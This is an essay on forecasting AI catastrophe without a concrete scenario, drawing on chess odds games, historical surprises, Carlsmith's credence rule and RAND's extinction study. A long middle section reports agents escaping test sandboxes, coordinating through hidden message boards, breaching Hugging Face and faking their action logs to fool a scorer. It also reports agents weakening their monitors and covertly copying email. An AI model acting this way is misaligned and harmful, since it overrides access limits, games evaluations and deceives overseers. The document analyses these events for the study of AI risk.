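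A plan that depends on a long, exact forecast of something this chaotic will fail, no matter how clever the planner is. But a good pinball player outscores a bad one, because she can use the flippers after seeing where the ball has gone. So chaos gives people some protection against plans that nobody can correct along the way, but much less against a system that keeps adjusting. Unpredictability alone also doesn't make a bad result more likely. The radical uncertainty that the economist Tyler Cowen emphasises is more like the uncertainty in pinball than in a game against Deep Blue, because it doesn't come from an opponent trying to win.

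The beginner knows that Deep Blue plays to win. A review in Lawfare explains that the book uses "goals" in this everyday sense, in which a chess engine behaves as if it wanted to win. The book makes no claim to know what goals a superintelligence would have, but argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people interfering. Similarly, *Vingean uncertainty* points out that someone who found an alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables were there to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for.

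But in chess one player's win is the other's loss, and wanting resources doesn't guarantee a conflict like that. A system might find it easier to trade with people, or its goals might include their welfare. In Yudkowsky's airport example, the passenger benefits from a skill he can't follow, as patients usually do with a surgeon. If we were sure that a superintelligence shared our aims, the same reasoning would make us confident of a good outcome that we couldn't picture. So the chess argument doesn't favour pessimism until somebody has shown that the goals would conflict.

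Chess also has a way to measure differences in skill. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score about 99%. These figures are based on a very large number of games. No such rating exists for running a country or outwitting a government, and an AI system could be far better than people at some of the necessary skills while remaining worse at others.

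Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, but people facing a new AI system would begin with nearly all the material, including the power stations, the armies and the computers the system runs on. Chess players can study this kind of imbalance by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts with pieces missing. The chess engine Stockfish, which isn't designed for such games, can lose to a competent amateur when it starts without its queen.

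Developers of another engine, Leela, trained versions of it for odds games, and those are much harder to beat. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela was beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games despite starting without a rook. In blitz, where players have only a few minutes each, a person needed to be close to International Master strength (one title below grandmaster) to break even when Leela had no queen. The queen-odds version had played nearly 700,000 games by then. These results may overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on human results against it, suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and that many play too fast because Leela does.

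These games count against assuming that a big head start is enough. A player who had tried only Stockfish would have thought a queen's advantage was enough, but Leela would have beaten most such players. No engine can overcome a large enough handicap, though, since a decent player will beat any program that has only its king and a couple of pawns. We don't know where humanity's head start falls between these two cases, or how quickly an AI system could reduce it. Such a system could earn money and win people over, whereas a chess engine can't use the pieces it captures.

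### The demand for a route

People ask for a concrete route for different reasons. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, wanted to know whether the danger was real. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a 2023 letter in The Batch, he describes seeking out people who worried about extinction and asking how it could happen. They suggested that someone might use AI to make a weapon, or that AI might wipe people out without meaning to, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying that it could happen. He says he can't prove that AI won't wipe us out, any more than he can prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and do the same.

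Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, made a milder request the same year in *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, published by Freethink. Well-known researchers had signed a 22-word statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cristianini favoured reducing any such risk, but thought such an alarming statement should come with an explanation of what the signatories feared.

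Ng is right that "it could happen" is a poor argument, but the argument from chess is for a stronger claim, that people would lose if certain conditions held. His example of aliens illustrates this. If aliens capable of interstellar travel arrived and wanted to destroy us, most of us would expect them to succeed without asking how. We don't worry about them because we have little reason to think they are coming or would be hostile. A sceptic about AI would therefore do better to ask why anyone expects such capable systems, and why their goals would conflict with ours, than to ask for the exact sequence of events.

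Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain instead that AI safety researchers describe loss of control in vague and a priori terms, reasoning from general principles rather than evidence. They argue that such work shows a catastrophe is conceivable but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They criticise a major 2025 report led by Yoshua Bengio for not specifying how an AI agent with the wrong objectives would cause large-scale damage. In their view, this lack of detail leads to the conclusion that, unless AI improves very abruptly, people could wait for clearer signs before responding.

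They do, however, think that AI agents built for military cyber operations are a credible route to catastrophe, and they want governments to limit the spread of these agents and make essential services more resilient. Their objection is therefore about delay and usefulness more than probability, and confidence about the outcome doesn't answer it. A beginner who knows she will lose, but not how, can't tell which part of her defence to strengthen, so she can only refuse to play. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, which is that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence. Refusing would be a great loss if the systems would have been safe, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the conditions hold.

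Another, empiricist reason to ask for details is that long abstract arguments often go wrong unnoticed. Sempere's worry about chains of imprecise concepts was one version of this. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who takes the danger very seriously, makes a similar point in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He says that people who try to make existing AI systems behave better can see whether their methods work, whereas it is easier to fool oneself in the abstract philosophising common in early writing on AI risk.

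This weakness is hard to attribute to one side, though. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If every premise were independently 90% likely, the difference would lower the probability that all of them were true only from about 56% to 54%. Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, and the disagreements over existential risk came mainly from causal claims and forecasts, not from facts about today's AI. Ng and the pessimists could reasonably ask each other to fill in the missing causal steps.

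Nielsen thinks people disagree partly because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) compares the study of superintelligence with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about warming because they trusted different simplified models. Scientists only began to develop satisfactory climate models in the 1950s and 1960s, and Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the "toy model stage". The chess argument is also a toy model. It shows fairly well that we can predict an outcome without describing the path to it, but it wasn't designed to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

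### Why convincing routes are scarce

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a widely used method of training chatbots on human feedback, was once asked why there were so few concrete accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. One of his guesses was that any detailed story written in a reasonable amount of time will look obviously wrong to a reader with relevant expertise. A story might have to deal with computer security, economics and how ministries work, and few authors know all of these well. Christiano thought it was demoralising to write something that an expert would see was wrong, especially if critics then used the mistake against the author's wider view. He added that such stories are hard and slow to write and have no clear use.

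This explains why good stories would be scarce even if the danger were real. Since they would also be scarce if it weren't, their scarcity is weak evidence either way. A more informative test is whether the author can easily replace a step that an expert rejects, or whether every replacement fails for the same reason.

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about this risk. The most troubling is that the best evidence for a danger would be a detailed and convincing way to bring it about, and publishing that would be dangerous. He mentions an investor who complained that pessimists never describe convincingly how things would go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks this vagueness is something to "celebrate and preserve".

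If responsible people don't publish their most convincing routes, published scenarios are a biased sample, and their weakness is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the good searchers from the earlier calculation would withhold about half of the convincing routes they found. If they published none, a credence of 10% should fall to about 6%, rather than to the 1.4% that would be right if they always published the convincing routes they found.

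But someone who has found nothing can also claim to have a secret. The claim would deserve more weight if the author had shown the route to a few trusted specialists who were free to say that it didn't work. Secrecy is also justified only for details that would help someone cause harm. Authors can still explain in public why an AI system would have goals its makers didn't intend, why tests would fail to reveal those goals, and why the people in charge would keep using the system, and sceptics are entitled to ask them to.

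Another of Nielsen's paradoxes is that a strong enough argument for a danger will lead people to prevent it. If someone in the early 1940s had shown that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, he says, people would have been much less likely to build the bomb. The most convincing scenarios may therefore be the ones that don't come true, but that wouldn't show they were wrong.

Nielsen also argues that a route people can describe in detail can't require superhuman intelligence. A reader who demands a full description of a superhuman plan is therefore asking for something no human author could supply. Authors can still be expected to describe some scenarios, because a system could also do harm in ways that people understand. Nielsen adds that some limits apply to any system, however intelligent. No system could break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5, so a scenario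 that required either would be wrong.

### How far the argument goes

If an AI system had goals that conflicted with people's, was far better than them at everything that mattered in the conflict, and wasn't held back by too large a handicap, it would be reasonable to expect people to lose. Requiring a description of how they would lose would be as unreasonable as requiring the winning moves before predicting that a much stronger chess player will win.

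The chess argument bears most directly on the fifth of Carlsmith's six premises, that AI systems already seeking power on a huge scale would go on to take it from almost everyone. He gave this 40%. If someone convinced by the argument raised that to 95%, the overall estimate would go from about 5% to about 12%. Even certainty about both the fourth and fifth premises would bring it only to about 20%, because the first three, about whether people are likely to build dangerous systems at all, multiply to about 21%.

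Yudkowsky and Soares would assign much higher probabilities to those premises, and they have arguments for doing so, but the Stockfish example doesn't support those premises. Stockfish's developers built it to play chess, gave it the aim of winning and set it against an opponent with the opposite aim. For AI, the equivalent conditions still have to be shown. Researchers can study them without writing a complete takeover scenario, by measuring what systems can do and looking for cases where they pursue aims that nobody gave them, though this wouldn't resolve Tom's worry about systems that behave well only while they are weak.

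## How well has the ability to picture events tracked what later happened?

Chess shows that people can sometimes foresee a result without foreseeing how it will come about. But we need past cases to learn how often dangers that nobody could picture have arrived, and how often people have pictured dangers that never did. These cases fall into four groups.

| | It happened | It didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
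| Someone had pictured it | A coronavirus pandemic; the attacks of 11 September 2001; nuclear weapons | "Grey goo"; mass computer failure on 1 January 2000 |
| Nobody had pictured it | The hole in the ozone layer | No list exists |

Most of these cases are less tidy than the table makes them look.

### Disasters that someone had pictured

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners ran an exercise called Event 201. In its scenario, a new coronavirus spreads from pigs to people on farms in Brazil and kills 65 million people within 18 months. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan within about two months of the exercise.

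The organisers could draw on past outbreaks, though. Two other new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and influenza pandemics had come every few decades. This history made a pandemic easy to picture and also gave people reason to expect one, so being able to picture it added little to the evidence. Nor did it guarantee that anyone would prepare properly. The UK's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planners had concentrated on influenza.

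The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US government, found that several people had imagined something close to what happened. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. In August 2001 an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, who was trying to get headquarters to take a suspicious flight student seriously, told them he wanted to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The commission nonetheless concluded in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination, and people often cite the attacks as an example of such a failure.

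Security staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also considered a suicide hijacking in 1999. They thought Osama bin Laden's followers would try one only as a last resort, because it would give them no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The staff could picture the event but discounted it because they wrongly assumed the hijackers would want to bargain.

The commission also wrote that leaders had not understood how grave the threat was. That sounds more like a failure to feel that the threat was real than a failure to picture it. The commission's members acknowledged that they were writing with hindsight. The Minneapolis warning stands out now because we know which of the FBI's many worries that summer came true.

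Nuclear energy is a mixed case because some people pictured it and others dismissed it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that he read about this in *The Times*, was annoyed by it, and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists in Chicago produced one in December 1942.

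Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, which fired particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. But his reason didn't cover a reaction in which each split atom releases the particles that split the next, and nobody knew of a suitable kind of atom until the end of 1938. In 1933 it would have been sensible to ask Rutherford rather than Wells whether atomic bombs were likely, but Wells would have given the better answer.

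### Fears that came to nothing

Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to the idea of tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. Drexler warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape and turn all living things to dust, an outcome later called grey goo. He calculated that if one machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours (36 doublings). In under two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they could find enough material and energy.

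The danger of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, became famous. But in 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The same year, Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no need for machines that copied themselves in the wild, and Drexler said he regretted having used the term "grey goo".

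Grey goo was very easy to picture, at least once someone had named it, but the picture left out how the machines would work, as with van Inwagen's transparent iron. It is an imperfect example of a false alarm because nobody has built the machines, so the fear hasn't really been tested.

Engineers worried about the "millennium bug" because many computer programs stored years as two digits and might fail when 99 became 00. People imagined dead power grids and falling aircraft. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs first. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also saw little disruption, which suggests that the worst fears were exaggerated, though nobody knows by how much. A count of which imagined disasters later happened doesn't separate those that people prevented from those that were never going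 to happen.

### A refrigerator gas

In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley breathed in a new refrigerant and blew out a candle with it to show his colleagues that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right. The gas was one of the chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers went on to use in refrigerators and spray cans around the world. But the chlorine in these gases destroys the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1930 nobody knew of any way that chlorine could do this, so even a long search for dangers would have missed it.

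Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone in 1974, before anyone had measured any damage, and they expected the loss to be gradual. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large share of the ozone above their station was disappearing every spring. The atmospheric models of the time didn't predict this because they left out reactions on ice clouds in the polar stratosphere.

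Between 1974 and 1985, there was a good argument that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, but little detail about what the damage would look like. The argument was right that there was a danger and wrong about the form it would take. Of these cases, this one is the closest to what people who worry about AI claim to have. But Molina and Rowland's argument rested on reactions that chemists could test in a laboratory, so people could check it without waiting for the damage.

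### The missing denominator

Counting cases like these can give a misleading estimate of how often imagination fails. If a historian collects 40 disasters and finds that somebody had pictured 30 of them beforehand, she can't safely conclude that a quarter of all disasters come as a complete surprise.

This may be true, but it doesn't help someone who can't picture an AI catastrophe. They need to know what fraction of the possibilities nobody pictured went on to happen. The historian has 10 that did, but she has to divide by the total, including those that didn't. Suppose she also finds 270 pictured dangers that never came, so that 30 out of 300, or 10%, happened. She can't compare that rate with the rate for unpictured possibilities, because she can't look up how many of those there were.

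| Unpictured dangers that never happened | Share of unpictured dangers that happened | Compared with pictured dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | About three times as likely |
| 90 | 10% | Equally likely |
| 9,990 | 0.1% | A hundredth as likely |

Her list of 40 disasters fits all three rows. In the first row, failing to picture a danger would be a reason for alarm, and in the last it would be very reassuring.

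The number of events that nobody pictured and that never happened is probably large. Chlorofluorocarbons turned out to have a disastrous property nobody had thought of, but there must be a great many industrial chemicals that did not. No archive records these unpictured possibilities, because anyone who writes down an example, such as a paint that makes bees lose their way home, has already pictured it. They also can't be counted in any natural way, since one possibility can be split into a hundred more specific ones.

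The numbers we have are also biased, because people are more likely to retell events that surprised them. They mostly remember failed warnings that were famous or funny, so the number of pictured dangers that never came is probably well above any historian's count. Vague predictions add another problem, because people can match them to events afterwards. The share of events that were pictured therefore depends on how much detail a prediction must include. Almost all of them were if "terrorists use an aircraft" counts as picturing the attacks of 2001, but almost none were if the prediction has to include the date and the buildings.

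Lists of past surprises and failed prophecies show that dangers nobody pictured sometimes happen and vividly pictured ones often don't, but they don't give a rate to apply to AI. Even a perfect count might not give the right rate, because it would mix possibilities that nobody had any reason to expect with ones that somebody had argued for, like ozone loss after 1974.

### AI pictures that have filled in

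AI is a different kind of test, because people had imagined scenarios with little detail and events have since filled in some of it. Carlsmith noticed this in early 2023. People who worried about AI had long warned of a race between companies, and then Google declared a "code red" and Microsoft's chief executive announced that a race had begun. They had also warned of strange and manipulative machine minds, and a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing began to threaten its users. Hobbyists released programs, including one called Chaos-GPT, that let a language model pursue goals on the internet.

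Other old pictures were misleading. Writers on AI risk used to discuss at length whether an AI sealed inside a "box" could talk its keepers into letting it out. In practice, companies connected their systems to the internet because customers wanted them to. In a 2015 survey of proposals for reducing the risk, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had argued that the owners of a boxed AI would be tempted to release it because it would be more useful outside, but their prediction seems to have been much less memorable than the picture of an AI talking its way out.

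### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents escaped from the sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, where OpenAI was testing them, without having to persuade anyone to let them out. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents can break into software. The sandboxes were supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but the agents reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

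In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the behaviour to May. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By the end of May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. In late June other agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and their activity brought it down on 4 July.

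OpenAI closed the holes it knew of and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages, in folder names. They also found another way onto the internet, collected Hugging Face passwords and access tokens that people had carelessly made public, and ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in on 20 July.

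METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two researchers to investigate with a third from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the rest.

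The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, a stranger motive than people first assumed. In late July Fortune (2026) reported the obvious explanation, that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers. The agents had also concluded, from reading a paper about the test, that the scorer would check how they got them. They researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked commands. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* none of this improved their scores.

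People had often imagined AI systems escaping from a test, and some had imagined them cooperating or hiding evidence. But nobody seems to have imagined hundreds of them running a research programme through folder names to fool an examiner who wasn't looking. As with the ozone hole, the general fear came true in a way people had not expected.

OpenAI's staff also had some of the relevant information beforehand. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders didn't know about the board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The FBI had a similar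 problem in 2001, when the right worry didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, mainly covered the week of 7 to 13 July, and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account of the motive is more careful than the early press reports, but it may still change.

### What the incident does not show

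The incident does not show that AI will cause human extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test. The damage was to servers, passwords and private code, and people regained control. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype the company had no plans to release.

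The agents also did little to make themselves independent. ITWeb points out that they earned no money, held no funds and bought no computing power, so they ran entirely on machines that other people paid for. But they kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until OpenAI began to shut the runs down on 19 July. A few refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The evidence shows that some steps in the old scenarios can happen. AI systems can coordinate in large numbers when their developer meant to keep them apart, get past the controls on their internet access, and go ahead with an attack that they recognise is outside their task. A sceptic who thought any of these steps was science fiction should change their mind about it. The evidence for the later steps, in which a system keeps its position against people who know about it and are trying to remove it, is about as thin as before.

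People still disagree about how close those steps are. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, warned in September that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a disaster but far short of extinction.

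Whether the incident should make someone more worried about extinction depends, as with a failed search, on how likely it was if a catastrophe is coming and how likely it was if not. Suppose a person has 10% credence in an eventual AI catastrophe. They think something like this was 90% likely to have happened by now if a catastrophe is coming, and still 60% likely if not, since companies that test hacking agents with the safeguards off might expect trouble in any case. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so their credence should rise to about 14%.

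People should have been willing to become less concerned after a year without alarming events. Carlsmith remembers someone saying in 2018 that he would let experience make him more concerned, but that only theoretical arguments could reassure him. Carlsmith says evidence doesn't work that way.

There have been more incidents since. t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026) briefly reports two in which OpenAI's agents tried to weaken the systems that monitored them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's disclosure on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the July attack a "significant loss of control" and thinks the next such event could as easily occur in financial markets. These reports make it less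 likely that July was a freak event, but they don't show how the later steps would happen.

Another case from November looks like a false alarm. A communications failure grounded flights across the United States for nearly five hours, and Microsoft and several banks had outages within days of it. Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, reports that the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology expert's suggestion that "super intelligence" might be responsible. Mullin gave no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). The aviation investigation has focused on a contractor's installation of a router in Arkansas, although investigators hadn't yet established why it overloaded the network. IBTimes UK reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft a shortage of network capacity. After a summer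 of news about rogue agents, it was easy to picture AI behind the failures, and the availability heuristic would lead people to overestimate how likely that was.

### How much more worried can you expect to become?

Many people have become more worried about AI each time more of the details became clear. Carlsmith thinks they could often have predicted that their worry would grow, and that if so, something was wrong with their earlier credences.

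He starts from the rule that a person's credence should equal the average of the credences they might later hold, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. It follows that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will grow x-fold. Suppose someone has a 1% credence in AI catastrophe and thinks there is a 20% chance that their credence will be 10% in five years. That possibility alone contributes 0.2 × 10% = 2% to the average, which is more than their current 1%. To be consistent, they can give at most a 10% chance to a tenfold rise and at most a 50% chance to a doubling.

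The rule is very strict for people who assign tiny probabilities. David Thorstad's figure of one in five million would have to grow 10,000-fold to reach 0.2%, so anyone who holds it should be at least 99.99% sure that their estimate will never rise that high. The rule also means that a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is less than a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

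A rational person's credence can still change in a predictable direction. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and become more worried, but your credence in dying will only rise from 8% to 10%. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position, and can expect to grow a little more worried as it gets nearer, but not to become terrified.

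Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to you. If it is, your credence in catastrophe will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Your credence today should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But suppose that from a distance the danger doesn't feel real, and you guess that you would be at only 20% after seeing a scary smart model. Then you get

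0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

If you would be at 50% after seeing the model, 18% is too low by your own future standards. It also breaks the rule, because a 2.8-fold rise from 18% to 50% should have at most a 36% chance, but you gave an 80% chance to the model that would cause it.

Someone could in theory make money from this. They ask you now to agree that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, you will sell them for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. You think the ticket would be worth $20, so you agree. When the model arrives you think it is worth $50, and you have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on a bet like this.)

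He thinks he made this mistake himself. His original 5% assumed a 65% chance of the relevant kind of AI by 2070, so his credence in catastrophe if people built it was 5% / 65%, or about 8%. He therefore expected to be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine, even when looking at perhaps billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. When he thought about it in those terms, he realised he would be much more frightened than that, so he abandoned the 5%. Someone who kept the 65% but expected to put the risk at 20% once the systems existed would get 0.65 × 20% = 13%, more than double his original figure.

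He had learned little about the world in between. He mostly noticed what he already expected to think later. A scenario with few details is enough for this, because you can imagine facing the machine and ask how worried you would be without picturing the catastrophe.

The weakness is that your future self may be wrong, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He thinks a nervous flyer shouldn't raise her estimate of the danger in advance just because she knows it will rise sharply when she boards. He generally trusts his later self more, since it will have seen things he hasn't, and he adds that the same should apply if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected. But he considers whether to trust that later self a judgment call, and the experiments on repeated imagining give some reason for caution, since someone who has imagined meeting a superintelligence for years may be frightened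 when they meet one, whatever it is like.

Carlsmith also warns against taking the arithmetic too literally. If someone demands your probability that the next president will be a potato, you might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, you should have been almost certain that you would never make such a change, but you had only made up two numbers. A person whose old estimate was a bad guess shouldn't keep it for the sake of consistency. He advises saying "oops" and changing the estimate.

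The rule is still useful for checking a reaction to news such as the July attack. Suppose a sceptic began 2026 with 1% credence in catastrophe and thought there was an even chance of a serious AI break-out that year. After the attack, her credence should be at most 2%, because 0.5 × 2% already accounts for the whole 1%. If it rises to 5%, the attack may have been worse than the break-out she had in mind. For instance, she may not have expected agents to falsify their own records, and that could justify a bigger change. If nothing about the attack surprised her, either the 1% was too low all along or she is in the position of the nervous flyer.

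## How have forecasters and analysts handled AI futures they could not picture?

Carlsmith tried to predict how frightened he would be of a machine that nobody had built yet. Analysts who advise governments about advanced AI have much the same problem. Some try to write out a catastrophe scenario and check whether anything would stop it. Others write one detailed future and later compare it with events, or describe several possible futures. Forecasters often skip scenarios and ask people for probabilities.

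### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thought pandemics and nuclear war were more real concerns than AI doom, but he proposed a project on whether AI could cause human extinction. He describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025) reports the results.

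Vermeer and his colleagues counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. A disease that killed 9,999 people in every 10,000 would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and left aside whether it would try. They took three dangers already seen as existential (nuclear war, engineered disease and the heating of the planet) and looked for what would prevent an AI from using each to cause extinction.

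RAND researchers reached different conclusions about three ways AI might cause human extinction. They found "no plausible way" for AI to do it through nuclear war, because people are too numerous and too spread out. For disease, they couldn't determine whether extinction was likely, but they couldn't rule it out. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they called deliberate heating of the planet "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear to them how AI would be instrumental in it.

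They concluded that in every case the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running once people were gone. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He opposes shutting down AI development, but supports AI safety research and measures, such as pandemic surveillance, that would be useful with or without AI.

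This work turned the vague claim that "AI might kill everyone" into a list of obstacles and four abilities that researchers can look for. The team began as sceptics, which makes the result better evidence, since sceptics are less likely than enthusiasts to accept an implausible route to extinction. But any sufficiently capable and determined actor might take the route they found. The finding suggests that extinction may be physically achievable, but it is much less informative about whether an AI would cause it.

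Failed attempts to describe a scenario could not establish the hypothesis, however many there were, though one good description would refute it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because hardly any scenario about future technology is conclusive. The RAND team checked three ways AI could kill everyone, but a reader who hears that they looked for such ways and found it very hard may assume they checked every one.

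The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, makes this complaint in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It points out that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI would restrict itself to these three methods. Its main objection is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or one in every 7,800 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

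The Rotterdam example supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The German army had already invaded, and the Netherlands was free again five years later because its allies abroad kept fighting. The Observatory would need to explain why people couldn't recover from losing control to an AI. It is right, however, that testing for direct extermination would miss this route. One commenter asked for a concrete counterexample to RAND's conclusion and was told that whoever controls a population can do what they want with it. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain how the AI gets control, which was already the weak part of the argument.

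### Listing what would have to fail

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki try to describe the catastrophe without telling a story. They use what they call failure-mode analysis to divide a route to catastrophe into transitions: something fails, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and afterwards they can't recover. Each transition needs its own evidence. Engineers who use the standard version of the method score each possible failure by how often it happens and how easily someone would notice it. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assign such scores or estimate the probability of extinction.

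Scenarios most often skip the last transition. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the future. Showing that things would be terrible for a long time doesn't establish either of the last two, because failing to recover for a century doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

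They also split the overall probability into two parts. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three after a catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 5% chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, leads to a permanent outcome. The chance of a permanent outcome through catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If there is also a 2% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total risk is 2.5%. Anyone who estimated the risk by picturing disasters would miss that 2%, which is four-fifths of the total.

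Sienicki and Sienicki partly accept the objection that extinction scenarios are science fiction. They agree that such stories can become more detailed than the evidence warrants, but point out that researchers already study some of the mechanisms, such as failures spreading between connected infrastructure systems. They suggest measuring narrower things, including how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. The events of July 2026 illustrate why it helps to measure these separately. OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents' message board in June, but staff let the test continue.

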